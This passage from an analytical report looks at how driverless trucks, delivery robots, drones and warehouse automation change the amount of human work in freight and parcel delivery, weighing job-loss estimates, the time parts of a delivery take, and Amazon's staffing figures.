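Kodiak's highway trucks also carried an observer in September 2026. The company had hauled freight between Dallas and Houston with safety drivers since 2019, covering more than 3.5 million autonomous miles. It said its trucks were now completing the 219-mile route without the observer taking control, including on the surface streets at either end. Kodiak AI (2026) expected to start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year. On 1 December, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described the company as nearing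 its highway debut.

### Who still works on a driverless truck

Once the cab is empty, the amount of human work in each remaining step depends on a different factor. The table combines Aurora's 2022 plan for its terminals with what the company was doing or testing in 2026.

| Leftover step | Who performs it | What determines the amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| Load and unload | Dock workers at the shipper and the receiver | Number of loads |
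| Couple and inspect | Terminal staff or, on dock-to-dock runs, presumably staff at the customer's yard | Number of trips |
| Drive the local legs | The carrier's local drivers | Number of loads that go through hubs |
| Fuel | Terminal staff; truck-stop staff in pilots | Miles driven |
| Rescue after a breakdown | Aurora's roadside team, with outside repair firms due to join | Number of breakdowns |
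| Monitor and advise | Remote specialists | Hours on the road, and how often a truck needs help |

Some of these steps, such as fuelling, can move to people who already do similar work. In Aurora's pilots, the truck drives itself to and from the pump, and truck-stop staff fill the tank. Aurora wants the truck to notify them before it arrives, so that a long run needs only a few minutes of somebody's time at each stop. According to Lockridge, Aurora was also arranging for firms that already repair ordinary fleets to repair its trucks when they break down, and expected them to start later in 2026.

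Loading, coupling and inspection take about the same time however far the truck goes, so they cost four times as much per mile on a 250-mile run as on a 1,000-mile one. This makes long hauls more profitable to automate, even without hubs. Fuelling and breakdowns increase with mileage, and a truck that drives 208,000 miles a year will refuel and break down more than twice as often as an average truck does now. The cost of monitoring depends on how many trucks one specialist can look after. Urmson said in July that the trends in remote assistance and on-site support were positive, but gave no figures for either.

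## How many truck drivers' hours would highway automation remove?

The highway leg fills most of a long-haul truck driver's day, so automating it could remove most of the human hours even if people kept all the other steps, most of which are short. Aniruddh Mohan of Carnegie Mellon University and Parth Vaishnav of the University of Michigan estimated in 2022 that highway automation could affect up to 94% of operator-hours in American long-haul trucking. Operator-hours are the hours of driver time needed to move a given amount of freight. The 94% figure is probably too high, but the loss of hours would still be large after correcting it.

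### How the 94% estimate works

Mohan and Vaishnav assumed that driverless trucks would run between transfer hubs, according to the University of Michigan's *New U-M study assesses the impact of automation on long-haul trucking*. They took about 1.5 million truck shipments of more than 150 miles from the 2017 Commodity Flow Survey, a federal sample of what American businesses ship and where.

For each shipment, they used Google Maps to split the route by speed, counting stretches at 50 miles an hour or more as highway and slower ones as urban. They placed half of the urban driving at each end of the route, calculated the driving time, and added the required 10-hour rest after every 11 hours of driving. Then they scaled the sample up to the whole country. The highway's share of the total hours is the share a machine could take over.

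The result depends on where and when the trucks can run. Each row of the table includes the rows above it.

| Where driverless trucks cover the highway leg | Operator-hours affected |
|---|---|
| Southern states only | 10% |
| All states from April to September | More than half |
| Trips over 500 miles, all year | About 33 percentage points more |
| All long-haul trips, all year | 94% |

Even the 10% figure holds only if trucks in the South run in all weather. If weather kept them parked 40% of the time, as it did Aurora's fleet in 2025, the share would be closer to 6%.

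### What counts as a driver's hour

The 94% applies only to trips of more than 150 miles, and most truck drivers don't make such trips. *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy* (Taylor and Waschik, 2022) puts long-haul drivers at 29% of heavy-truck drivers. If all heavy-truck drivers worked equal hours, 94% of long-haul hours would be about 27% of all heavy-truck drivers' hours.

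Counting rests as operator-hours also raises the highway share, because long trips need rests and nearly all of those fall on the highway leg. For estimating jobs, working hours are the fairer measure. There is a case for counting rests, since a driver asleep at a truck stop can't take another load, but the calculation leaves out the nights local drivers sleep at home.

Loading and waiting are missing altogether. FMCSA (2014), a study for the federal agency that regulates truck safety, puts the average time to load or unload at two hours. At about one stop in ten, drivers waited beyond that, for 1.4 hours more on average, which adds only 8 minutes to the average stop. But Lockridge (2024), in *Truck Driver Detention Study Shows Some Improvement*, reports that for-hire trucking as a whole lost more than 135 million hours to such delays in 2023, about as many as 65,000 people work in a year.

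The next table shows how much these choices matter for two invented hauls. Both include an hour of local driving at each end, two hours at each loading dock, and a highway leg at 60 miles an hour.

| What counts as driver time | Highway share, 240 highway miles | Highway share, 960 highway miles |
|---|---|---|
| Driving and required rests, as in the 94% estimate | 67% | 93% |
| Driving only | 67% | 89% |
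| Driving, loading and unloading | 40% | 73% |

The estimate for the longer haul stays close to the published figure until dock time is included. On the shorter haul, a person would still do most of the work. The last row assumes the driver stays with the trailer at the dock; a driver who can drop it and leave saves much of that time.

Dock time can also force extra rests. Besides the limit on driving, drivers may be on duty for at most 14 hours between rests, according to Supply Chain Management Review's *Is underutilization of truck drivers exacerbating the driver shortage*. A trip with 11 hours of driving and four at the docks is too long for one legal shift, but Mohan and Vaishnav's method would count it as a single day's work.

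### Do long-haul drivers do much besides drive?

Researchers disagree about how many of truck drivers' hours highway automation would remove. Gittleman and Monaco (2019), in *Automation Isn’t About to Make Truckers Obsolete*, point out that drivers check vehicles, secure cargo, keep logs and serve customers, and that many of these steps are "nowhere close to being automatable". Groshen, Helper and colleagues (2018), in *Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future*, cite an estimate from J.B. Hunt, a large carrier, that its drivers spend only about half their working time driving.

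The nine people Mohan and Vaishnav interviewed, including five truck drivers, described a much narrower job. The drivers call for help when the truck breaks down and do minor repairs at most. They often go several weeks without direct contact with their employer. Some union contracts rule out maintenance and unloading. None of the drivers saw a major barrier to automated highway trips, though several mentioned bad weather, missing lane markings and lost GPS signals. The researchers found the drivers through podcasts, YouTube channels and introductions. Five drivers can't represent the whole occupation, but they had little reason to exaggerate how easily a machine could replace them.

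Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different drivers. *Driverless?* (Viscelli, 2018) uses industry data and interviews to compare segments of trucking. Drivers who haul full trailers between large warehouses have few duties besides driving, as do "linehaul" drivers, who move trailers between a carrier's own terminals. Local delivery and specialised freight involve far more handling and customer contact.

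The two accounts can also be true of the same driver, because one lists steps and the other describes how the hours are spent. On the 960-mile haul, the driver might couple the trailer, inspect it, secure the load, sign the papers and refuel, and still spend 16 of 22 working hours on the highway. Automating the highway leg would remove nearly three-quarters of the hours but leave all the other steps to a person. The duties that Gittleman and Monaco list are good evidence that trucking will still need people, but they don't show how many.

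### Would local driving make up the loss?

According to the trade publication SCDigest, Uber predicted that with 1 million self-driving trucks on the highways, close to 1 million jobs would shift from long-haul to local work. Uber also predicted that cheaper shipping would increase freight and create about 400,000 more jobs. A shift of close to 1 million jobs is hard to believe, since Taylor and Waschik count only about 540,000 long-haul drivers.

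Extra short-haul work is also unlikely to make up for the lost highway hours, as Mohan and Vaishnav conclude. If automation removes 94 of every 100 operator-hours, 6 remain. If cheaper trucking then raises the volume of freight by 50%, those 6 hours become 9, so local drivers gain 3 hours against the 94 lost on the highway. Mohan and Vaishnav's own estimate is slightly more favourable, with the loss falling from 94% to 89%. They also doubt that freight would grow by as much as 50%, because trucks already carry about 70% of American freight by weight. In Taylor and Waschik's model, the output of for-hire trucking companies rises by only about 8% by 2050.

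Freight would have to grow almost 17-fold to restore all 100 hours. Including dock time makes the developers' claim less far-fetched, but the 960-mile haul would still need 3.7 times as much freight, and the 240-mile haul would need 67% more. The claim is therefore weakest for the long trips where driverless trucks save the most money.

Viscelli is more optimistic about the number of driving jobs and thinks new ones might outnumber those lost. Much of that growth would be in parcel delivery because of online shopping. Those jobs could employ former truckers, but many would appear even without highway automation.

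### Why the job estimates differ

Estimates of the heavy-truck driving jobs at risk run from under 100,000 to almost 1.7 million, partly because of confusion about how many truck drivers there are. Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, argue that press reports often misread the federal classification, which groups heavy-truck drivers with delivery drivers and sales staff who drive a route. In 2016 that group had about 2.7 million members, of whom 1.5 million drove heavy trucks.

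Official statistics put the number of heavy-truck drivers at 1.85 million in May 2019. Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), a leaflet from a developer of self-driving trucks, gives 3.3 million truck drivers of all kinds, about 400,000 of them long-haul. If 10.5% of drivers leave the occupation each year, the rate Taylor and Waschik use, 1.85 million drivers would produce about 195,000 openings a year without any growth. Replacing drivers who leave could therefore explain much of the more than 240,000 annual openings that the leaflet presents as a sign of growing demand.

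The highest estimate is in a table from the Economic Policy Institute's *Goldman Sachs economists predict that trucking will shed about 300,000 jobs*, which lists 80% to 100% of the occupation as threatened. The other estimates are lower mainly because they cover fewer drivers or assume a less capable machine.

| Source | What it covers | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Groshen and colleagues, highway stretches only | A tenth of their full-autonomy estimate | 92,000–100,000 |
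| Viscelli | Long-distance drivers at large fleets | 294,000 |
| Gittleman and Monaco, as Mohan and Vaishnav cite them | Long-haul drivers | At most about 400,000 |
| Taylor and Waschik | 80% of 540,000 long-haul drivers | About 430,000 |
| Groshen and colleagues, full autonomy | 60–65% of all heavy-truck drivers | 919,000–996,000 |
| Economic Policy Institute | 80–100% of all heavy-truck drivers | 1.34–1.68 million |

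Viscelli divided the revenue of the largest carriers in each segment by the revenue that one driver brings in. For ordinary dry trailers, $30.5 billion divided by $174,000 gives about 175,000 drivers. The estimate leaves out small carriers, which may not be able to afford driverless trucks. But their drivers could still lose work if larger competitors cut prices, so the total of 294,000 may be too low. Groshen and colleagues took their percentages from industry experts and call them "admittedly speculative". Taylor and Waschik cap automation at 80% because some loads, such as hazardous materials, would still need a driver. Their long-haul share comes from a 2002 vehicle survey.

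Automating only the highway leg would most plausibly remove a few hundred thousand jobs, and Vaishnav sums up the 2022 study the same way. The million-job estimates hold only if trucks can do nearly everything, including driving on city streets.

### Job losses without layoffs

Taylor and Waschik's paper extends modelling that the US Department of Transportation published in 2021. In their model, employment in for-hire trucking in 2050 is 17% to 20% lower than it would have been without automation. Long-haul drivers are laid off only in the fastest scenario, during five years, and never at a rate above about 10,000 a year. The rest of the reduction comes from drivers who leave as usual and aren't replaced. By 2050, the industry hires about 20,000 long-haul drivers a year, compared with about 110,000 without automation.

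The fastest scenario already looks much too fast. It assumes that about 24% of the long-haul fleet, or roughly 169,000 trucks, will be automated by 2027, whereas Aurora planned to have 200 by the end of 2026. A slower rollout gives retirements more time to absorb the job losses. But Groshen, MacDuffie and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Driverless Future Also Jobless?*, estimate that self-driving cars and trucks together would cost each displaced worker $80,000 to $120,000 on average.

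Taylor and Waschik conclude that laid-off drivers could always find short-haul work, because about 138,000 short-haul drivers leave the occupation each year. That comparison shows there would be enough vacancies, but it doesn't account for their pay or location.

### What the local jobs are like

Viscelli expects driving to and from transfer hubs to resemble driving at seaports, which is among the worst-paid work in trucking. In the mid-2010s, most port drivers were contractors, who earned about $29,000 a year, while those who were employees earned about $35,000. Long-haul drivers of full trailers earned roughly $47,000 to $54,000. The 83,000 linehaul drivers in Viscelli's estimate have the most to lose because they earned $60,000 to $69,000 and tend to stay in their jobs for years.

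SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication, says instead that short-haul routes pay better than long-haul ones. The comparison depends largely on which local job is considered and whether pay is measured by the year or by the hour. Viscelli notes that many long-haul drivers work 80 hours a week, while port drivers averaged 59. Over 50 weeks, $47,000 for long-haul driving and $35,000 for port driving both come to about $12 an hour. A driver who moved from long-haul to port work would lose about a quarter of the annual income but would work fewer hours and sleep at home.

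The way drivers are paid could make the change worse for them. Many carriers pay by the mile and little or nothing for waiting, so a day of short trips with several dock stops includes more unpaid time than a day on the highway. Nearly all of Mohan and Vaishnav's interviewees found short-haul work unattractive for reasons like this.

Location is another obstacle, because hub jobs would be on the edges of cities and around 40% of older truckers come from rural areas. Location alone made at least one driver who spoke to Mohan and Vaishnav reluctant to switch to short-haul work. New recruits increasingly come from cities, so the local jobs may suit them better than they suit displaced long-haul drivers.

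## Why does the last mile still need people?

In a dense city, parcel drivers spend most of their day finding parcels, walking, getting into buildings and handing things over, and a self-driving van does none of that. Small robots and drones now make some deliveries without a courier at the drop-off, but the customer usually does the last part of the work instead.

### A parcel driver's round

The driver loads the van, drives to the delivery area, parks, finds the right parcel, walks to the building, gets in, and hands the parcel over or leaves it somewhere safe. If nobody answers, the driver has to find a neighbour or take the parcel back to the depot. The driver also collects returns from some customers.

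*Understanding the Impact of E-commerce on Last-Mile Light Goods Vehicle Activity* (Allen, Piecyk and colleagues, 2018) reports how long all this takes. In October 2016, surveyors accompanied 25 rounds in central London. The average round lasted 7.3 hours, not counting time in the depot, and delivered 118 items to 72 customers from 37 parking stops. The van was parked for 62% of the time. The table splits the day further, using the study's average distances and speeds and assuming that drivers walk at 5 km an hour.

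| Part of the round | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drive between the depot and the delivery area | 1.1 | 15% |
| Drive between stops | 1.7 | 23% |
| Walk (7.9 km) | 1.6 | 22% |
| Find parcels, enter buildings, hand over, collect returns | 2.9 | 40% |
| Total | 7.3 | 100% |

The 62% of time spent parked includes unloading parcels and getting proof of delivery as well as walking, which by this estimate takes only about a third of the parked time. The study's summary attributes the whole 62% to walking. FTC2050, the project that ran the fieldwork, gives a slightly higher parked share of about 65%.

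Central London is an extreme case, with many offices and very slow traffic. Even there, the share of time spent parked ranged from 33% on one round to 77% on another. Drivers who deliver to scattered houses surely spend more of the day driving.

### What a self-driving van would save

A self-driving van saves almost no paid hours if the driver still rides along to deliver packages on foot. It might save time spent looking for parking, and it could meet the driver at the end of a walking loop, but the carrier still pays one person for most of a day.

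To save more, the carrier has to let the van travel without anyone inside. Suppose a porter waits in the neighbourhood and the van brings the parcels. The porter skips the trip to and from the depot, which saves 15% of the hours, so the porter delivers about 1.2 times as many parcels per paid hour. If the porter also never needed to travel between stops, the saving would reach 38%, and the porter would deliver 1.6 times as many. That is hard to achieve, because the porter still has to get from one stop to the next. The vans in the study averaged only 7 km an hour within the delivery area, but walking the same distance at 5 km an hour would take about 1.4 times as long.

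The job can be split this way even when a person drives the van. Allen, Piecyk and colleagues (2021), in *Combining on-foot porters with vans for last-mile parcel deliveries*, describe a London trial in which porters made the deliveries on foot. Better planning can also save time without automating the driving. Neither carrier in the 2016 fieldwork used routing software, partly because such software assumes that a van can stop at the customer's address. *Optimising parcel deliveries in London using dual-mode routing* (2018) planned the driving and walking together for one real round of 144 parcels and cut its calculated total time by more than 20%, which is more than the porter saves by skipping the depot.

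Driving takes up more of the day in the suburbs, but a self-driving van would still need to carry a porter because the houses are too far apart to walk between. That would remove most of the saving.

### Few parcels per stop

A truck driver's time is divided among all the boxes in the trailer. If the trailer with the coffee machine holds 500 boxes and the 240-mile haul takes four hours, the highway leg takes about half a minute of driver time per box. Even an 18-hour haul of 1,000 miles would take only 2.2 minutes per box, compared with 3.7 minutes per item on the London rounds. The truck also has only one destination, often with a loading dock and staff to receive the goods, while the van driver in London had 72 destinations.

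The time needed per customer depends on how many customers the driver can serve from each parking place. If a round has *S* minutes of driving to and from the depot, *N* customers, *d* minutes of driving per stop, *n* customers per stop and *w* minutes of parked time per customer, then each customer takes

$$t = \frac{S}{N} + \frac{d}{n} + w$$

minutes. For the average London round, that is 0.9 + 1.4 + 3.8, or about 6.1 minutes. With one customer per stop instead of two, it would be 7.4 minutes, and with five it would be 5.2. On a rural round with ten minutes of driving between single customers, it would be almost 15. Greater density therefore helps a lot at first, but in London it can't bring the time below 4.7 minutes unless the walking and handing over also get faster. They probably would if all five customers lived in the same building.

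Failed deliveries add more work. Allen and colleagues cite estimates that 13% to 14% of online orders in the UK arrived late or when the customer was out, costing retailers and carriers £771 million in 2014. Only 8% of small items bought online, by value, would fit through a letterbox. If one visit in ten fails and the driver has to come back, the carrier makes 1.11 visits per successful delivery, which cancels most of what the porter saved. Shoppers also sent back 20% to 30%, by value, of the clothing and footwear they bought online.

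### Where the 41% and 53% come from

Articles on delivery often put the last mile at 41% or 53% of costs. The 41% figure is usually credited to Capgemini's *The Last-Mile Delivery Challenge*, published in January 2019. The study surveyed more than 2,870 consumers and 500 executives, according to GlobeNewswire (2019), and dealt largely with food and grocery shopping.

The 53% is harder to trace. SmartRoutes' *Last-Mile Delivery Statistics*, a software vendor's page, credits it to both Capgemini and the research firm Insider Intelligence, while DHL's *Courier Service* repeats it as fact. SmartRoutes presents the two numbers as a rise from 41% in 2018 to 53% in 2024, but they may measure different things. GOFO's *Mastering last-mile delivery cost* describes the 41% as a share of total supply chain costs, which normally include warehousing, while DHL's 53% is a share of shipping costs only. The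 same delivery cost is a larger share of a smaller total, so there may have been no real increase.

The dollar figures have the same problem. MetricRig's *Last-Mile Delivery Cost Per Package* gives $10.10 as the average American cost in 2026, "up from $9.40 in 2024", but an infographic for the Capgemini Research Institute's 2019 study already gave $10.10 as the average cost of a delivery.

That is also far more than the labour seems to cost for a parcel in a dense city. Statista's *Estimated last mile e-commerce parcel delivery costs in high-density urban areas* put labour, the largest cost, at about $2.10 a package in the United States in 2017. The London rounds suggest a similar figure, since 3.7 minutes at $30 an hour comes to $1.85. Grocery orders are heavier, and a driver delivers fewer of them per trip, which may explain much of the gap.

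The last mile may well be the most expensive part of many deliveries, as Capgemini says, but neither percentage is reliable enough to use in calculations. Both would also overstate the gain from automation, because last-mile costs include vans and fuel as well as the driver.

### Robots on the pavement and in the air

Pavement robots avoid the parking problem because they are small enough to go right up to the building. Starship Technologies, an Estonian-American company, runs the largest fleet. Serve Robotics, which Uber spun off in 2021, delivers restaurant meals in American cities. In Seoul, the delivery platform Baemin sends robots from one of its own grocery stores, and its competitor Yogiyo uses them for restaurant orders.

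Delivery drones avoid the street. Zipline and Alphabet's Wing lower the package on a line, while Amazon's MK30 drone releases it from a few metres above the ground.

| Service | Scale or capacity | Reach | Who loads it | Who covers the last metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship | Over 3,000 robots | 2.2 km driven per delivery on average | Shop staff | Customer, from the pavement |
| Serve | 792 robots active on an average day, some of them in hospitals | Neighbourhood trips | Restaurant staff | Customer, from the pavement |
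| Baemin | Over 20 robots | 2.5 km from the store | Store staff | Customer, from the ground floor |
| Yogiyo, trial in one Seoul housing complex | About 130 food outlets | 1.2 km | Restaurant staff | Robot, to the door of the flat |
| Wing, Amazon and Zipline drones (2025) | Up to about 5, 5 and 8 pounds | Roughly 6 to 10 miles | Shop or warehouse staff | Customer, from the garden or yard |

Much of what a van carries is too heavy for the drones. None of the three could carry a ten-pound coffee machine, and replacing one London delivery round could take more than a hundred flights.

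Every service in the table needs someone to load the machine, and loading can limit the business more than the journey does. Serve Robotics (2026) told investors in August that almost two-thirds of delivery orders in its areas couldn't go by robot because of difficulties connecting to restaurants' internal systems. Carscoops' *Grubhub And DoorDash Are Taking The Delivery Robots Uber Didn't Want* (2026) describes Serve's response, a countertop device that alerts staff when a robot arrives. The device makes loading easier to organise, but a person still has to carry the food to the robot. Serve has also opened a depot in Miami where it charges, dispatches and maintains its robots.

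### How much human time the robots use

According to Baemin's published figures, its delivery robots covered 99.2% of their distance without human help (Lee, 2026, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*). One remote operator can now supervise more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025, because interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of the original number (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*).

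According to the headline of Rojas's article, remote staff still steer the robot through every crosswalk. That can't be right if the 99.2% figure is correct, because the remaining 0.8% is only 8 metres in every kilometre, about the width of one street. But distance understates how much help the robots need, because a robot that waits five minutes for an operator covers no distance in that time. Some of the help also comes from unpaid bystanders. Researchers who studied online videos saw seven pedestrians push a robot that had got stuck.

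Having one operator for every 20 robots probably saves less than the 95% of labour that the ratio suggests, because most of the robots are probably standing still at any moment. Lee reports that the fleet travels more than 7,000 km a month and operates 14 hours a day, which is about 17 km an hour for all the robots together. At 8 km an hour each, only about two would be moving at a time. If one operator is on duty throughout, each kilometre takes 3.6 minutes of the operator's time, so a 3 km round trip takes about 11 minutes, roughly the time a rider on a scooter could take to cover the same distance.

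Baemin could reduce the operator's time per delivery by giving the robots more orders. Orders in June 2026 were about 240% higher than a year earlier. The newest robot is also faster, with a top speed of 15 km an hour (Ko, 2026, *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*). It weighs less than 100 kg, and Korean safety rules had limited the heavier previous model to 10 km an hour.

Serve's accounts show how expensive idle robots can be. In the second quarter of 2026, Serve Robotics (2026) earned $3.2 million and spent $12.0 million providing its services, before research and overheads. Its robots, including those in hospitals, were available for 9,809 hours a day in total, so the company spent roughly $13 and earned less than $4 for each hour a robot was available. Advertising brought in nearly half of the revenue from food delivery, so customers and restaurants paid even less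 for the deliveries themselves. In December, Serve announced new driving software that had cut interventions by a third in early use, according to Rojas. Fewer interventions should reduce the cost of supervision, but they won't bring in more orders.

Starship Technologies reports much better results. Its *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports 10 million deliveries in eight countries and says the robots cross more than 125,000 roads a day without active human supervision. The company says each delivery costs $3 to $4 less than one made by a courier. In April it described about $1 a delivery as a long-term target, and by June it said it was close to getting below £1, according to Stenlund's *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor* (2026). These are the company's own numbers, and neither of its announcements shows how much of the cost is remote staff,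 repairs or recharging.

Starship's choice of customers is somewhat better evidence. In June, Starship Technologies (2026) said that its robots made about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland. It also said it would leave American university campuses and move more than 1,200 robots to grocery and hot-food delivery in cities. Campuses are easier to drive on, with short distances and little traffic, so the company probably expects to earn more in cities.

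### When the customer does the last part

Starship's and Baemin's costs don't include the trip to the kerb, which an unpaid customer now makes instead of a paid courier. The head of Baemin's robotics lab told 전 (2026), in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*, that nearly 60% of customers collect their order within a minute. But some people hesitate to use the robots because they have to come down to the ground floor, and user numbers grew more slowly than Baemin wanted even when it offered free delivery. These customers seem to value having the order brought to their door more than saving the delivery fee.

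Parcel lockers and collection points use the same idea without a robot. Suppose a driver puts 40 parcels into a bank of lockers in 20 minutes. That is half a minute per parcel, compared with 3.7 minutes on the London rounds, so the driver saves about two hours. Deliveries also no longer fail when customers are out. But if each of the 40 customers makes a special ten-minute trip, together they spend almost seven hours. If they pass the lockers on the way home from work, they spend very little extra time.

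Lockers can therefore reduce or increase the total amount of human work, depending on where they are, but the carrier's payroll shows only the saving. British shoppers were slow to start using lockers and collection points. Allen and colleagues report that these handled only 1% of online sales in 2016, partly because of the charges, while collection from the retailer's own shops, which was usually free, accounted for 25% of online clothing and footwear sales. Those figures are ten years old, and pick-up points have since become common in some countries, especially France.

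### Deliveries with no worker at the door

Yogiyo's trial is the best counter-example, because neither a courier nor the customer has to cover the last metres. Since late 2025, its robots have carried meals to the doors of individual flats in Raemian Leaders One, a housing complex in Seoul. The robots open the shared entrance and take the lift. 전 (2026) reports in *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상* that Yogiyo expanded the service in 2026 from food outlets in the immediate surroundings to about 130 within 1.2 km.

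This is possible because the restaurants are close, the meals are light, and the people who control the building have agreed to let robots in. The building also has level floors, and its doors and lifts can communicate with the robot. Once Yogiyo has prepared the complex, it can use the same entrance and lifts for every later order, as the sand hauliers in Texas do with their sites. A street of old houses with steps and garden gates has no shared entrance or lifts to reuse.

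Baemin's robotics head says that robots can already handle lifts and entrance doors, and that the harder part is getting construction companies to cooperate and settling what residents would have to pay. The company expects a mix of ground-floor and door-to-door delivery to become common in two or three years at the earliest. 변 (2026) reports in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* that Baemin wants to use its robots in high-rise blocks that human riders find hard to enter. Robots may therefore replace couriers in these blocks sooner than at ordinary front doors.

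*Robot delivery dog dumps hot steaming packages on your doorstep* (Borrás, 2026) describes another design for ordinary front doors, a four-legged robot called R-dog whose makers hope it will replace gig workers. If such a robot could ride in a self-driving van and climb steps reliably, the two could take over the driving and much of the walking. Driving and walking together made up 60% of the time on the London rounds. A person or a more capable robot would still have to find the right parcel in the van, get past locked entrances and decide what to do when nobody answers.

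## What happened when warehouses and ports automated some steps?

Warehouses and container ports began automating long before driverless trucks carried freight, so there is a longer record of what happened to their workers. Amazon's newest warehouses need noticeably fewer people for the same output, although the company still employs about 1.5 million. Automated ports need fewer drivers in the container yard but are generally no more productive than other ports.

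### Robots that carry the shelf

Warehouse staff receive goods, store them, move them around the building, pick the items for each order, pack them and load the parcels onto trucks. In a traditional warehouse, pickers spend much of their shifts walking between shelves.

In 2012, Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a robot maker in Massachusetts. A Kiva robot drives under a tall shelf, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where a person takes out the item. The robots eliminated most of the walking, but workers still had to pick the items.

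Carrying a shelf is much easier to automate than picking items from one. Every shelf has the same base, the floor is flat, and the robot never touches the goods. A picking robot has to find one item among many and grip it firmly enough to lift it without crushing it or knocking over the others. In Church's *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout*, an Amazon robotics director describes machines that squeeze yoghurt pouches too hard or knock down ten shampoo bottles while picking another, and tennis balls are especially difficult.

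Robots have since become better at this. In 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, an arm with a camera and a suction cup, and said it could handle about three-quarters of the kinds of item in its warehouses. If each item in an order has a 75% chance of being one the robot can pick, it can complete only 42% of three-item orders without a person. Robots have also started to put goods on shelves, for example at a warehouse in Garner, North Carolina, according to QOSHE's *What will the robot jobs apocalypse look like?* (2026). WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots* reports that at Amazon's large Delaware warehouse, a robot takes containers of packages to the dock door and a person loads the truck.

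Some pickers were left with a physically harder job. Fortune (2019) reports that the news organisation Reveal found serious injuries at 28 Amazon warehouses to be more than twice as common as in the industry overall. At one in Tracy, California, the rate nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. Amazon replied that it records injuries more thoroughly than its rivals do. A plausible cause is that people who no longer walk between picks make the same reaching movements more often. Melonee Wise, who ran a competing robot company, blamed Amazon's system for awkward movements such as reaching up high. Amazon says its newer Sequoia system addresses this by bringing goods to workstations designed to reduce strain.

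### What Amazon's payroll shows

Amazon deployed its millionth robot in July 2025 and had robots in more than 300 facilities, according to Ticong (2025) in *Amazon’s Robot Fleet Hits 1-Million Milestone, Boosts Efficiency by 10%*. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, loosely estimates that by November 2026 it had well over a million robots and perhaps 1.5 million, roughly as many as it had employees. Comparing the two totals is a poor measure of how much work the robots do, since a machine that only carries shelves counts as one robot.

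Amazon employed more people as it added robots. Its American workforce more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, to almost 1.2 million, according to a New York Times article that Picciano quotes in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*. Sales also grew enormously over those years, so the robots may still have saved labour.

Two figures from a Wall Street Journal analysis are easy to misread as evidence of large savings. Amazon's average staff per facility fell from 1,000 in 2020 to 670 in 2024, and packages per employee rose from 175 a year in 2015 to 3,870 in 2024 (The Washington Times, 2025). Part of the fall in staff per facility comes from Amazon opening many small delivery depots, which never needed a thousand people (Fortune, 2025).

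The second figure is even less useful as a measure of warehouse productivity because it counts only packages that Amazon ships itself, and in 2015 outside carriers handled most of Amazon's deliveries. The 2015 number works out at less than one package per employee per working day, which is too few for a functioning warehouse. Much of the 22-fold increase must therefore come from Amazon taking over its own deliveries, largely with contract drivers who aren't on its payroll.

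Individual sites give better evidence. Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, opened in 2024 with eight kinds of robotic system. It needs about 25% fewer staff, according to internal documents summarised in Particle.news' *Leaked Documents Outline Amazon Push to Automate 75% of Operations*. Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites. The Times also described an older warehouse near Atlanta with about 4,000 workers. Amazon expected it to handle 10% more items with up to 1,200 fewer people after a refit, which would reduce labour per item by up to about 36%.

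New technical jobs replace only a small part of this work. A manager at one heavily automated site told the Times that about 100 of its 2,500 jobs involved overseeing robots, according to Futurism. If the site needs 25% fewer people than an ordinary one, it employs about 830 fewer, even counting those 100.

### Jobs cut and hires avoided

The documents, which the Times reported on in October 2025, were mostly about avoiding future hires. Amazon's automation team expected to avoid more than 160,000 American hires by 2027 and to save about 30 cents on each item, according to Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025). The number of avoided hires would reach 600,000 by 2033, as Shibu (2025) reports in *Amazon Aims to Replace 600,000 Future Hires With Robots*. The longer-term goal was to automate 75% of operations. This is much more ambitious than having 75% of orders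 start in a building with robots, which Amazon said it had already exceeded a year earlier (Fortune, 2024), because many people work in those buildings.

Avoiding hires can reduce human work as much as layoffs do. Amazon expected to sell twice as much by 2033 without increasing its American headcount. If each person works the same hours, the labour per item halves. The plan also implies that Amazon would need about 1.8 million people in the United States without the robots, and a third fewer with them. The people who would have taken the extra jobs don't appear in any count of layoffs. Amazon did announce a major round of layoffs soon after the leak, but it was for white-collar staff.

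Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and misleading and reflected the view of one team. That objection is reasonable, since an automation team has an incentive to promise large savings. Amazon also pointed to plans to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season, but seasonal hiring doesn't indicate how large its workforce will be in 2033. Jacobin's *A Sober Look at Amazon’s Automation Drive* (2025) also doubts that mass job losses are coming and expects more surveillance and gig work instead.

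The 30 cents is small compared with the cost of the last mile, where the driver's labour alone cost about $2.10 a parcel in the estimate for dense American cities. Amazon is now trying to automate the depots between the warehouse and the van. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon eyes 'fully automated' delivery stations*, describes a plan called Project Tetromino, which might use trays that put parcels in the right order for loading. A driver who no longer had to search the van would save time at every stop but would still have to deliver the parcels.

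### Ocado's robots and the cost of an empty warehouse

Ocado, a British online grocer, sells its warehouse system to supermarkets in other countries. Robots run along the top of a grid of stacked crates, lift out the ones needed for an order and bring them to a person or a robotic arm for picking. This takes much less labour than sending staff round a shop, but it needs an expensive building and doesn't shorten the drive to the customer.

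The following numbers are invented. Suppose it takes an hour to pick a 50-item order in a shop and 12 minutes in an automated warehouse, and labour costs $25 an hour. The building and robots cost $10 an order when the warehouse is full. Delivery costs $12 from a nearby shop and $16 from the warehouse, which is farther away.

| Where the order comes from | Picking | Building and robots | Delivery | Total |
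|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | $25 | – | $12 | $37 |
| Warehouse, full | $5 | $10 | $16 | $31 |
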